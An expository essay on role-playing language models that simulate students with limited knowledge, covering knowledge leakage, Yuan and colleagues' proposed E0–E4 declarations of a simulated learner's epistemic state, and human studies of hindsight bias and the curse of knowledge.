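# Declaring what a role-playing language model may know, and whether a model can unknow what it was trained on

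## Role-playing models and the knowledge their characters should lack

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text and produces, piece by piece, what should come next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and people often have them play characters, such as a child in a maths lesson, a voter, or a guard in a computer game. Many of these characters should know far less than the model does. For example, a model that can solve university maths problems may have to play an eight-year-old who cannot yet borrow in subtraction, without showing any knowledge of more advanced maths.

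Much of the discussion of this difficulty comes from research on simulated students, programs that produce a learner's answers, errors and dialogue. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argued that language models "cannot truly 'unknow'" what they have learned, and proposed that every simulated student come with an explicit declaration of what it can access at each moment. Here, saying that a model "knows" how to borrow means only that it borrows correctly when asked to subtract, whether or not it has beliefs or awareness.

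### Weights and input

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces from the text it is given. During training, software has the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous quantities of text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. By the end, the weights hold a great deal of arithmetic, history and gossip, but not as entries that a person could look up and delete. The adjusting stops when training ends, so chatting with the finished model does not change its weights.

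The model also draws on its input, or context, which is all the text available to it when it answers, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. It uses the input and the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the input and repeats the process. Its own earlier sentences therefore become part of the input, so once a simulated pupil has written out a correct step, the model can draw on that step for the rest of the lesson.

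A model's answer doesn't show which content came from its weights and which from its input, because both enter a single calculation. Researchers therefore classify the content by the model's behaviour. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), a framework for measuring how much models rely on the text they receive, counts anything in the output that the input entails as contextual knowledge and everything else as parametric knowledge (parameters are the model's weights). This definition suits facts better than skills, which are usually what matters with simulated students. If a question contains the numbers 182 and 125, for example, their difference counts as contextual because the input entails it, even though the model learned how to subtract in training.

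When a prompt conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model doesn't reliably follow either one. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore text that conflicts with their training. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, kept the model's weights and a claim in the prompt fixed and varied only how authoritative the claim appeared. This changed whether the model followed the claim or its stored knowledge. They then swapped some of the model's intermediate values between the high-authority and low-authority versions of a prompt. The swap reproduced 30 to 68 percent of the shift across three families of models, while control swaps reproduced almost none.

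A role prompt such as "You are Raphael, a third-grader who does not understand borrowing" changes which continuation fits, but it deletes nothing from the model's weights or the rest of the input. If the answer key appears earlier in the input, the model processes it along with the role. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) treats the model and its sampling procedure as a simulator, and calls it "a far more powerful entity than any of the simulacra", meaning the characters it generates. On a related view, even the ordinary chatbot is a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes models as learning to simulate many characters from their training text, after which further training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Developers train the Assistant to be helpful and accurate, so a prompt for a confused pupil works against that training.

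### Who needs a character that knows less

Teacher training may be the use that depends most directly on characters lacking knowledge. Yuan and colleagues point out that trainees get few hours in real classrooms and cannot count on meeting a wide range of pupils. A simulated pupil with a specific misunderstanding lets them practise finding it by asking questions. But if the pupil understands everything after one hint, the trainee has practised for a situation that rarely occurs.

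Developers of tutoring software and exams have a different use for simulated pupils. They want to try out material on them before real children see it. *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) compares this to a crash test. If the simulated pupil is too able, hard questions look easy and poor explanations look adequate.

Outside education, survey researchers have models answer questionnaires as particular kinds of people, and a model playing someone who never follows politics should not show detailed knowledge of it. In games, guards and shopkeepers should not act on conversations they could not have heard. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studies this failure, borrowing psychologists' term for people's difficulty in setting aside what they know. *Staying In Character* (2026) tests for the same problem in fiction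 by posing multiple-choice questions to characters from eight novels, each at a given point in the story. When the character could not yet know the fact, the correct choice is to decline, and a model that picks the true answer fails the item.

Forecasting tests also belong to this group, though less obviously. A researcher measuring how well a model predicts elections can wait for the next one or ask about a past election as though it had not happened. The second method is much faster, but if the result was in the training text, a high score may reflect memory more than judgement.

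The unwanted knowledge in these cases is either in the model's input or in its weights. The whispered conversation in the game is in the input, so a designer can in principle leave it out. The arithmetic the pupil should not know and the forecaster's election result are in the weights, and editing the prompt cannot remove them.

### A pupil who writes 63

The correct answer to 182 − 125 is 57. Because 2 is smaller than 5, one borrows a ten, which gives 12 − 5 = 7 in the ones column and 7 − 2 = 5 in the tens. A pupil who has not understood borrowing may instead subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, getting 3 in the ones and 6 in the tens, and write 63. This pupil makes the same mistake on every problem that needs borrowing, but correctly writes 62 for 187 − 125, which needs none.

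A misconception is a wrong rule that a learner applies consistently wherever it fits. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) calls such rules "bugs" and accepts one only if it generates a pupil's answers to an entire test, so a bug must predict both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. A slip is an occasional error with no stable wrong rule behind it. A pupil who understands borrowing has made a slip if they take the ten, forget to reduce the 8 to 7, write 67, and then do the next ten problems correctly. A pupil who forgets every time has a misconception, which is among the 101 faulty procedures that *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) writes out as executable programs.

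A single answer is often not enough to tell which rule a person followed. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil, Max, who subtracts 284 from 437 and gets 253. His teacher explains that he forgot to take 1 from the 4 after borrowing. Max doesn't understand, because he never borrowed; he took the smaller digit from the larger. The teacher's mistake is easy to make, since both rules give 253 on this problem (13 − 8 and 8 − 3 are both 5). On 182 − 125, a pupil who borrows but forgets to reduce the next digit gets 67, while one who never borrows gets 63.

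Diagnosis therefore requires a set of problems chosen to separate the possible explanations. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI teaching agents, includes a good example in which the smaller-from-larger rule reproduces all of a learner's answers to eight subtraction problems. The learner gets only the two problems without borrowing right, a pattern that general carelessness cannot explain. Trouble with borrowing across a zero cannot be the whole explanation either, because three of the wrong answers are to problems without a zero.

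Isomorphic items are questions with different surface details that take the same steps to solve. "A baker makes 391 rolls and sells 347; how many are left?" is isomorphic to 182 − 125. A pupil whose rule gives 63 for 182 − 125 should answer 56 to the baker question, where the right answer is 44. A simulated pupil that answers 63 and then 44 has not applied its rule consistently. Real children are inconsistent too, and Chen and colleagues cite research showing that students often fail to carry what they know from one setting to another. A single switch is therefore weak evidence that the simulation has failed, and a pattern of switches towards the right answer is stronger.

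A role-played character needs a knowledge boundary, the line between what it may use and what it may not. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) give a detailed example in Raphael, a simulated third-grader used to train teachers. Raphael works out 325 − 74 as 351 because he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. He knows his subtraction facts up to 20, understands place value and can explain carrying in addition, but he does not understand borrowing or know that addition can check a subtraction. If the teacher walks him through the correct procedure, he follows it, then returns to his own method on the next problem. A simulation in which Raphael cannot work out 18 − 9 is as inaccurate as one in which he borrows unaided.

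Leakage occurs when knowledge or skill from beyond the boundary influences what the character says or does. Xu and colleagues call this "competence leakage". In one of their examples, the teacher asks how many apples would remain if she took 30 from 325. The simulated pupil correctly answers 295, but the simulation has failed because Raphael's rule gives 315. In another example, the pupil is offered a hint and replies that the trouble probably came from subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time. A child who could state the error that clearly would be unlikely to still make it. Leakage can also accompany a wrong answer, as when a pupil writes 63 but mentions that there was no need to "regroup", a concept that the profile excludes.

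### Simulated students made of rules

Simulated students are much older than language models, and the early ones were built from explicit rules. BUGGY, which Brown and colleagues developed in the 1970s, broke subtraction into small procedures, such as finding a column difference or borrowing from the next column, and stored an average of two or three faulty versions of each. Switching in a faulty version simulated a pupil with that bug. With the smaller-from-larger version, for example, the program answered 15300 − 9522 with 14222. Trainee teachers set the program problems until they thought they had found the bug, then had to answer five new problems as the pupil would. SimStudent, from Carnegie Mellon University, learned its own if-then rules for algebra from worked examples and yes-or-no feedback, but it built them from basic operations that its designers had listed in advance. In *A Computational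 Model of How Learner Errors Arise from Weak Prior Knowledge*, Matsuda, Lee and colleagues (2009) gave one version operations such as "get the denominator" and another only shallow substitutes such as "get the first number". On 11 test problems, the shallow version made as many as 22 errors of the kind real students make, while the better-equipped version made hardly any. Too much knowledge could thus make even an early simulated student unrealistic, but the designers could remove the excess operations from the list. These programs had no hidden expertise, because all their skill came from their rules and operations.

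Each subject needed its own hand-built structure, and Yuan and colleagues note that the approach scaled poorly to open-ended subjects. The systems also could not hold a conversation. BUGGY asked trainees to describe the bug in their own words and saved their answers, but did not use them because no language system at the time could have interpreted them.

Language models removed that limit. A trainee can now ask the pupil to explain the sum with apples, try it another way, or say why the 6 goes there, and get a fitting reply. A designer can create a new pupil from a page of description like Raphael's instead of a network of procedures, in history as readily as in arithmetic. But the model has no list of procedures from which a designer could delete borrowing, so the designer now sets the pupil's limits through instructions to a system that can already do everything beyond them. Yuan and colleagues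 call the resulting difficulty the competence paradox: a broadly capable model must behave like someone who knows only part of a subject, and its errors may be superficial departures from expert reasoning instead of the products of a stable wrong rule.

A model told to follow a wrong rule does not always follow it. Chen and colleagues described a misconception in plain words to three open-weight models and told them to apply it to a problem. On average, the models gave the answer that follows from the misconception 47.5 percent of the time, although they solved 68.5 percent of problems correctly when asked to solve them normally. Some failures may be leakage, in which the model reverts to the correct method, and others may be mistakes in applying the incorrect one, but we can't tell them apart from the score alone. The three models are also not among the strongest of late 2026, so stronger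 models might do better. BUGGY, by contrast, always executed whichever faulty procedure its designers had switched on.

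## The proposal to declare what a simulated learner can access at each turn

BUGGY's designers knew what their simulated pupil could do because they had written every procedure it ran. Yuan and colleagues want developers of simulated students built on language models to document comparable information. Their January 2026 paper is a conceptual proposal based on a literature review. They searched six research databases, screened the 973 records they found, followed citations, and kept 73 papers on simulated students. They used these papers to work out what such a simulation has to get right and what its developers should report.

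### Student simulation as constrained generation

Yuan and colleagues respond to the competence paradox by treating student simulation as constrained generation. The model may give any reply that a learner in a particular state of knowledge could have given, and no others. One way to write this down is to call the pupil's state at turn t sₜ and the conversation so far xₜ. A model normally draws its reply from the probabilities it computes from xₜ. Under the constraint, it should draw only from replies that are possible for a pupil in state sₜ. A rule U then works out the next state from the old one and from whatever happened during the turn, eₜ:

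sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, eₜ)

If the teacher's hint taught the pupil nothing, sₜ₊₁ is the same as sₜ.

Three requirements follow. *Fidelity of error* means the pupil's mistakes are ones a learner with those gaps would make, such as answering 63 for 182 − 125. *Epistemic consistency* means the pupil's answers and explanations all fit one state of knowledge until something changes it. The *boundary of competence* is the knowledge boundary, which the pupil must not cross, even to give a better answer.

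A simulation can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A simulated pupil who answers "I don't know" to everything stays within its boundary and never contradicts itself, but makes none of the errors that a trainee teacher needs to see. One who applies a different wrong rule to each subtraction problem may make a believable mistake every time, but a child with a single misunderstanding would not give that set of answers.

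### What a declaration contains

The developer writes the constraint down as an epistemic state specification, which covers what the learner can access at a given moment, where its systematic errors come from, and how both change over time.

Besides knowledge, access includes concepts, strategies, representations (ways of showing a quantity, such as written columns or bundles of sticks) and resources such as a calculator or a worked example. Resources matter for judging leakage because a pupil who does not understand borrowing can still use a calculator to get 57. The same correct answer may therefore be leakage in a lesson without a calculator but legitimate in a lesson with one.

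Yuan and colleagues grade declarations on five levels, E0 to E4, and provide a reporting card, a checklist that developers complete to claim a level.

At E0, *unspecified*, the developer gives a role and little else, for example "You are a third-grader who is weak at maths." Both 63 and 57 are compatible with this prompt, so neither answer could show that the simulation had failed. *AgentSchool* (2026), a simulation of schooling with many language-model agents, likewise criticises a biography that describes a student as "weak in geography", because it doesn't specify which concepts are weak or how a misconception should affect the student's later reasoning.

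E1 is *static bounded*. The developer names specific things the pupil does not know, such as two-digit subtraction with borrowing, and identifies where the system enforces this limit, which stays the same throughout. Yuan and colleagues put GPTeach and HypoCompass at this level. GPTeach lets new university teaching assistants practise office hours with simulated programming students, each with a fixed confusion written into the prompt. HypoCompass users learn debugging by helping a simulated student whose code contains a bug. The model may write code for the users but may not suggest what is causing the bug.

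At E2, *curriculum-indexed*, the system keeps and updates a record of the learner's state. The developer must name the state variable, list the events that change it, and show at least one case in which different values lead to different behaviour. For subtraction, a simple variable could be a mastery score for borrowing that rises after successful practice. The paper's example is Agent4Edu, which generates artificial answer records for developing adaptive tests. It tracks each learner's proficiency and lowers their recall over time according to a forgetting curve.

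A mastery score of 0.2 predicts that the pupil will often be wrong but not what the pupil will write. To predict the answers themselves, a developer using E3, *misconception-structured*, lists the wrong rules a pupil may hold, identifies the mechanism that turns each rule into an answer, and shows that it produces similar errors on items with the same structure. Generative Students, a system for finding badly written multiple-choice questions, marks each concept as mastered, unknown or confused with another named concept. MATHVC, a simulated middle-school classroom, stores for each character a version of the maths problem with specific errors inserted. A controller program filters or regenerates any reply that mentions a variable missing from that character's version.

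E4, *calibrated or learned*, requires data from real students. Developers must name the dataset, say which parts of the model they fitted to it, test the model's predictions of how people will respond, and compare simulated with human learning over time. For the borrowing pupil, they might use school records to estimate how many children stop using the smaller-from-larger rule after one worked example. None of the five systems that Yuan and colleagues classify in detail reaches E4.

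### A specimen for the borrowing pupil

The declaration below is an invented illustration, with a new problem at each of three turns. The correct answers are 57, 44 and 127.

| | Before teaching | After an irrelevant hint | After targeted teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's action | Sets 182 − 125 | Tells the pupil to write more neatly, then sets 391 − 347 | Works through 64 − 28 by untying a bundle of ten sticks, explains why the digits cannot swap places, then sets 273 − 146 |
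| Concepts | Place value and subtraction facts up to 20, but not borrowing | No change | Also understands trading one ten for ten ones, but not borrowing across a zero |
| Strategies | Takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column | No change | Borrows from the next column |
| Representations | Written columns | No change | Written columns and bundles of ten |
| Resources | Pencil and paper; no calculator or worked example | No change | Pencil and paper and the worked example; no calculator |
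| Source of errors | Misconception: smaller from larger | No change | Occasional slip: forgets to reduce the next digit |
| Expected answer | 63 | 56 | 127, or 137 with the slip |

The declaration makes the answers easier to interpret. If the pupil writes 44 at the second turn, the simulation has probably used borrowing before anyone taught the pupil to borrow. An answer of 133 at the third turn would mean the pupil still subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, despite a declaration that the teaching had replaced that rule. A proper test would use several problems at each turn.

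The table also needs an update rule, since it covers only two possible actions by the teacher. *AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) provides a good example. It describes a simulated student built for training tutoring programs, and cites Yuan and colleagues' case for representing the student's knowledge explicitly. Under its rule, the student's state doesn't change after praise, a request to try again, an irrelevant comment or a bare final answer. The student moves from a misconception to mastery only if the teacher challenges or displaces the wrong belief and also supplies or derives a valid method. If the teacher rejects the old method without offering a usable new one, the student may end up with no method.

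The most important part of the update rule may be its list of events that should leave the learner unchanged. According to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), a faithful simulator should keep reasoning from its misconception and revise it only when feedback addresses that reasoning. Models that are only prompted to hold a misconception can abandon it after unrelated feedback. If the rule covered only successful teaching, developers would have no grounds for calling this a failure.

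### The case for requiring a declaration

Yuan and colleagues want every paper on a simulated student to include a specification, mainly because it makes claims falsifiable. Almost any behaviour fits the claim that a program simulates a struggling third-grader. But if a developer declares that the simulated pupil has the smaller-from-larger misconception, the pupil should make the corresponding error even when someone rewords the problem or changes the numbers, and anyone with access to the program can check whether it does.

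A second reason for the specification is that it helps readers compare systems. Two papers may both report results for "low-ability" students, even though one system simulates children who lack a concept and the other simulates children who know it but make careless mistakes. Averaging or ranking such results would mean little. The simulations may also serve different purposes, so the proposal includes a framework that classifies each system by the behaviour it is meant to reproduce and the setting in which people use it. A program that generates wrong answers for a test needs a realistic spread of errors, whereas one that simulates learning needs gradual improvement and sensible reactions to feedback. Readers can use the specification and the classification together to tell whether two evaluations measured the same thing.

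The authors also recommend pairing the language model with a separate record of the learner's state and a defined rule for changing it, which they expect will help developers trace a failure to the state, the transition or the interface. Suppose the example pupil writes 44 after the irrelevant hint. If the record listed borrowing as something the pupil could do from the start, the state was wrong. If the hint caused the record to change, the transition was at fault. If the record still shows the misconception, the error is in the interface, because the model failed to turn a correct state into a matching reply.

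*AdaTutor* applies this diagnosis to its simulated student. After each message from the tutor, one call to a language model updates the student's recorded state, and a second writes the student's reply without changing that state. Ambati and colleagues tested the update on 40 pairs of problems and student profiles, half with a missing skill and half with a misconception. Feedback that addressed the difficulty changed the relevant part of the state in all 40 cases. That part never changed in the four control conditions, in which the tutor asked the student to retry, gave irrelevant information, taught a different skill, or revealed the answer.

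The condition with the revealed answer helps distinguish access from knowledge. The simulated pupils got 82.5 percent of the problems right when they could see the answer, as expected, since they could copy it. When they tried again from the same recorded state without the answer, they got 7.5 percent right. Relevant teaching had a more lasting effect. The researchers removed the lesson from the model's input and set 300 new problems that needed the same skills, and accuracy rose from 5.0 percent with the old state to 67.7 percent with the updated one. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the change in the written record produced the difference.

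The replies were much less reliable than the record. A second language model judged that only 58.1 percent of 270 replies before tutoring, and 61.1 percent of 180 replies during it, fitted every gap and misconception assigned for that problem. The same judge approved 29 of the 31 state changes during tutoring, so most of the errors seem to arise when the model turns the recorded state into a reply. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because human raters who labelled a sample of the pupils' skills agreed with one another only 41.8 percent of the time. Ambati and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one might follow its assigned state more closely.

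A model may also find it harder to keep to several limits in one reply. In the 40-case experiment, where each problem involved only one of the pupil's difficulties, replies fitted the recorded state in about 90 percent of judgements. In the larger sample, which included pupils with two to four relevant difficulties, the rate for individual skills before tutoring was 78.1 percent. The samples differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but the explanation is plausible.

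A declaration could also help trainee teachers notice a pupil who learns too easily, which Yuan and colleagues call a "pedagogical placebo". They suggest showing users the pupil's active state as one safeguard. A trainee could then see, perhaps after the session, that the pupil's sudden success contradicted its record.

### A declaration does not enforce itself

Yuan and colleagues write that they carried out no empirical evaluation or classroom trial, and that their claims about resolving the competence paradox therefore remain unvalidated. Their five case studies apply the levels to existing systems, but do not compare a simulated student that has a specification with an otherwise identical one that lacks it. That comparison is needed to find out whether specifying the state reduces leakage, and they call for controlled studies of that question.

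A declaration is probably not enough by itself. The paper on GPTeach, an E1 system, reports that the simulated student sometimes solved the code too quickly. Raphael, the simulated third-grader, had a detailed written profile, but Xu and colleagues found many replies that did not fit it. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) put limits modelled on Yuan and colleagues' specification into a prompt and found that the simulated students' accuracy came barely any closer to that of real students.

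The reporting card does not rule out this problem. Developers claiming E1 have to say where they enforce the knowledge boundary, but the acceptable answers range from a hard constraint to text in a prompt. MATHVC's controller can stop a reply before the user sees it, though only if it detects a violation, such as a forbidden variable, whereas an instruction in a prompt provides no such check. The card would be more informative if it also required developers to report how often the system crossed its boundary in testing.

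A related weakness is that the proposal depends on developers being able to enforce strict limits through system design. Its authors concede that fragile prompts and opaque commercial models may prevent this. Limits on resources are the easiest to enforce, since a developer can leave a worked example out of the input. It is far from obvious how a model could "unknow" a skill in its weights, such as borrowing.

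Declarations are still useful as a standard for testing, even when they do little to improve the behaviour they describe. Xu and colleagues could identify Raphael's violations because his profile set out what he should and should not be able to do. Without it, they could not have recognised a correct subtraction as a violation. The argument for mandatory reporting depends only on this more modest benefit to testing.

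### Problems with the levels

The scale from E0 to E4 combines two different questions, how explicitly the developer has described the learner's state and how well the simulation matches real people. E1 to E3 mostly concern the description, while E4 concerns the match. A system can do well on E4 without any explicit list of misconceptions.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, though the researchers do not claim a level for their system. They first trained a model on records pooled from many learners, then adapted a separate copy to each of 60 individuals in chess, English writing or mathematics. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's actual move 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4 prompted to play the same person. Whatever the simulators learned about each player's weaknesses is in their weights, and training does not require anyone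 to write it down.

This system arguably meets the data-grounding part of E4. But the reporting card lets developers claim a level only if they also meet the criteria for every level below it, starting with E1, and the first criterion for E1 is a list of what the student does not know. A simulator fitted closely to real people could therefore be rated E0, below one whose developer had written a sentence about borrowing and never tested it on a child.

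*StudentSim* also shows why "calibrated" needs a more precise meaning. Yang and colleagues score a simulator's response to tutoring by whether it moves to the answer the guidance points towards. That is a sensible test of whether a simulator can use guidance, but real students often fail to take a hint. A simulator that always accepted correct advice would get a perfect score while learning much faster than the student it imitates. It might match the student's answers before tutoring but misrepresent how that student learns.

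The paper's own classifications have similar problems. Agent4Edu is rated E2 because the levels form a single ladder, even though it starts from ability estimates based on real data and its developers compared the statistical patterns of its output with those of human learners. Generative Students is rated E3, although E2 already requires a rule for updating a student's state and its case study describes none. Even the definitions of E1 and E2 are hard to combine, because E1 requires a state that does not change and E2 requires one that does. Separate ratings for the declared state and the evidence from people would avoid most of these problems.

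Readers may also mistake a higher level for a better simulation. Generating plausible errors for a debugging exercise may need only E1, and GPTeach's evaluators cared more about whether trainees could practise handling a frustrated or anxious student than about exactly what that student understood. Mandatory reporting need not push every project towards E4, since a developer could report E0 on the card and explain why the purpose requires no more.

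A declaration also makes knowledge look tidier than it is. Yuan and colleagues admit that they idealise knowledge boundaries for clarity, and that those of actual models often fluctuate or remain indeterminate. Real children are inconsistent too, so a simulated pupil that imitated them faithfully might fail E3's test of consistency across isomorphic items, while an unrealistically regular one would pass. The specification could allow for this variation by stating how often the pupil uses each rule and in what circumstances, but choosing those frequencies well would require data from real children.

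### The same demand in social simulation

In March 2026 a position paper made a similar argument about social simulation, in which many language-model agents stand in for the members of a society. A common shortcut is to put news of an event or a new policy straight into the agents' prompts. The paper objects that this confuses the existence of information with people's awareness of it. In a real town, some residents would hear of a new regulation at once, others weeks later and many never, and who heard when could determine what happened next.

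Its remedy is to make the flow of information an explicit part of the simulator. A visibility mechanism determines what each agent observes at each step, a scheduler determines who acts, and an update function changes each agent's beliefs and memories. Developers would keep versions and logs of these mechanisms so that outsiders could inspect them. This closely resembles Yuan and colleagues' proposal, in which access to resources corresponds to visibility and the rule for learning corresponds to the update function.

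The position paper also answers the criticism, which applies equally to simulated students, that explicit rules bring back the rigidity of older, hand-built models. It replies that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and software settings, where they are harder to find. The prompt "You are a third-grader who is weak at maths" involves at least as many assumptions as the specimen table, but it leaves the model to fill them in, and nobody can see how it does.

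The proposals differ in how much of the declared limit a developer can enforce. In the position paper's notation, an agent's action aₜ comes from

aₜ ~ P(· | oₜ, mₜ; ℓ)

where oₜ is what the agent observes, mₜ is its recorded beliefs and memories, and ℓ is the configuration of the language model, including which model it is. The visibility mechanism controls oₜ, so it can keep an announcement from an agent by leaving it out of that agent's input. Knowledge in the weights enters through ℓ, which the mechanism does not filter, so an agent playing a resident who has never heard of a regulation may still draw on it if the regulation was in the training text.

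## What it would mean for a model to unknow something

A model playing a pupil still has whatever it learned in training, however carefully a developer declares what the pupil can access. Yuan and colleagues write that models, "unlike human learners", cannot genuinely unknow a method once they have internalised it, so expert knowledge keeps shaping their reasoning when they play a novice. They call this entanglement with prior knowledge "irreducible". Their paper does not test the claim, and whether it is true depends on what unknowing means and which people we compare the models with.

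### Four senses of unknowing

Someone who says that a model has unknown borrowing could mean at least four things, and each needs a different test.

| Sense | What has to be true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | The character never expresses the knowledge | Read the character's replies |
| Unused | The knowledge makes no difference to the character's answers or choices | Change or remove the knowledge, keep everything else the same, and compare the behaviour |
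| Unrecoverable | Nobody can get the knowledge back out of the weights | Drop the role, rephrase the questions, examine the model's internal values and retrain it briefly on related material |
| Never learned | The model did not acquire the knowledge in training | Inspect the training data |

Reading the replies is the easiest test, but a character can use knowledge without stating it. Suppose a model plays the borrowing pupil by working out each correct answer and then writing a different number. On 182 − 125 it might write 63, which is convincing. On 187 − 125, a real pupil with the smaller-from-larger rule would write 62, but this model would write something else because 62 is correct. Its replies would depend on the right answer even if they never mentioned borrowing.

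Choices can also reveal knowledge. Zhang had game characters choose between two places to search after an event they could not perceive. Switching the hidden fact from one place to the other made the four models in this test 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to send the character to the matching place. Zhang could run this test because the hidden fact was a sentence in the input. Nobody can swap a skill in the weights as cleanly, so for arithmetic the best available comparison is usually with a model or person that lacks the skill.

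Even knowledge that has no effect on a character may be easy to recover. A model playing a pupil could follow the pupil's wrong rule perfectly for an hour and still write 57 as soon as the user ended the role-play and asked for the answer. One correct answer is enough to show that the knowledge is there, but even a hundred failures don't show that it is gone, because some other prompt might have worked. Unlearning, or further training to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, therefore has to meet a demanding standard.

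Even if unlearning met that standard, and nobody could extract an election result from a model that had once learned it, the result might have affected what else the model learned, such as which kinds of candidate tend to win. Removing the fact may not undo that, so a forecasting test on the election could still be unfair. Only the model's training history can show that it never had the information. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* gives the example of a model whose weights date from before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. When playing a helpful assistant, it can name France, the 2018 winners, as world champions without being told to act ignorant. Developers can aim for this kind of ignorance by training a model only on text from before a chosen date.

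A model that never learned something may still state it, because it can guess it or work it out. A pupil who understands place value might invent borrowing in subtraction without being taught it, and a model might too. If a model playing a pupil did this, it would count as leakage only if the declaration ruled out discovering the method as well as already knowing it.

Yuan and colleagues' definition of student simulation requires replies that stay within the knowledge boundary, so the model must not use knowledge outside it. They argue that models cannot unknow things because the knowledge is still in the weights and can be recovered. But knowledge can be present without affecting a task. A translator's knowledge of chess makes no difference to most of her translations. Knowing subtraction is much more relevant to a subtraction lesson than knowing chess is to translation, so some influence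 seems likely, but experiments are needed to find out how much.

### People who have to set their knowledge aside

A child who cannot borrow in subtraction never learned how, so the child has not unknown anything. The contrast with "human learners" therefore compares a model that has the knowledge with a person who does not. It would be fairer to compare the model with an expert playing a novice, such as a teacher who pretends not to follow so that a student has to explain. Yuan and colleagues mention this technique but object that it takes a lot of work and does not scale. People also forget things, but they cannot do so on request, and they often forget only partly. Someone who cannot recall an old phone number may still recognize it in a list.

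Psychologists have studied how well people can reason as if they did not know something. In experiments from 1975, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), participants read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account. Others also read that one of the outcomes had happened, but the outcome varied by group, so most of these reports were false. In all 24 comparisons, participants gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, with an average increase of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff called this effect "creeping determinism", and researchers now call it hindsight bias.

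The second experiment is the closest to a role prompt. Fischhoff gave 80 students an outcome for each event but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates still rose by 9.2 points, not significantly less than without the instruction. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. The outcome also changed which details seemed important. Students who had read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution after several defeats. The instruction to ignore the result did not remove this effect, so students were still using the knowledge even though they left it unstated.

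Experts may not remember very reliably what it was like to be a novice, which may limit any advantage that having been one gives them over models here. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Asked weeks or months later to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

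The evidence for hindsight bias in this design is mixed. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. Both failed replications added a measure of depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent. The bias may well be real, but Fischhoff's original figures poorly predict its size in a new group of people.

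A natural objection to such experiments is that participants had no reason to try hard. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, therefore paid people for accuracy. First, 51 business students forecast the 1980 earnings of eight companies from financial reports. Other students then saw the same reports with the real earnings filled in, and earned money for each close guess at the first group's average forecast. Camerer and colleagues expressed the possible bias as

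E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w·E(X | I₁) + (1 − w)·E(X | I₀)

where X is the company's earnings, I₀ is what the first group knew, and I₁ is the same information plus the real figure. The left-hand side is the informed person's guess at the uninformed forecast. If w is 0, the person has set the extra knowledge aside completely, and if w is 1, they have assumed that everyone shares it. Suppose the first group forecast earnings of $3.00 a share and the real figure was $4.00. A guess of $3.40 would give a w of 0.4.

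The guesses leaned towards the real earnings, even though this cost the participants money. Telling people the correct answer after each guess did not reduce the bias. The bias was about half as large among students who traded assets whose value depended on the first group's forecasts, partly because the less biased traders were more active. As a check, Camerer and colleagues also asked students who had never seen the real earnings to guess the forecasts, and these students showed no systematic bias.

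Camerer and colleagues called this bias the "curse of knowledge". In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) tested adults for it with a task based on one for young children. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that a red container now stands where the blue one was. Adults who knew that the violin was in the red container gave a 34 percent chance that Vicki would look there first, while those who knew only that it had moved gave 23 percent. Knowing the location made no significant difference when the violin had been moved to a container in a less plausible spot.

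Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, later ran seven experiments, most of them much larger than the original, and found a smaller effect of knowledge, 0.20 standard deviations rather than 0.47. They also questioned whether the task measures what it should, because in two of the experiments people gave the red container higher ratings even when they knew the violin was in a different one. Samuel (2023), in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, lists three other studies that reported the effect, but suggests that such biases may be more likely when people judge under uncertainty.

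These experiments show that knowledge can distort people's judgements about those who lack it, though often only slightly. They do not rule out an expert acting as a novice. Following an explicit wrong rule is probably much easier than estimating what an uninformed person would think. BUGGY's trainee teachers had to follow such rules, and an adult who knows the smaller-from-larger rule could presumably write 63 without much effort. Judging which hint would help a child who has never understood borrowing should be harder, because there is no rule to follow. A simulated pupil in a teacher-training program has to make such judgements at almost every turn.

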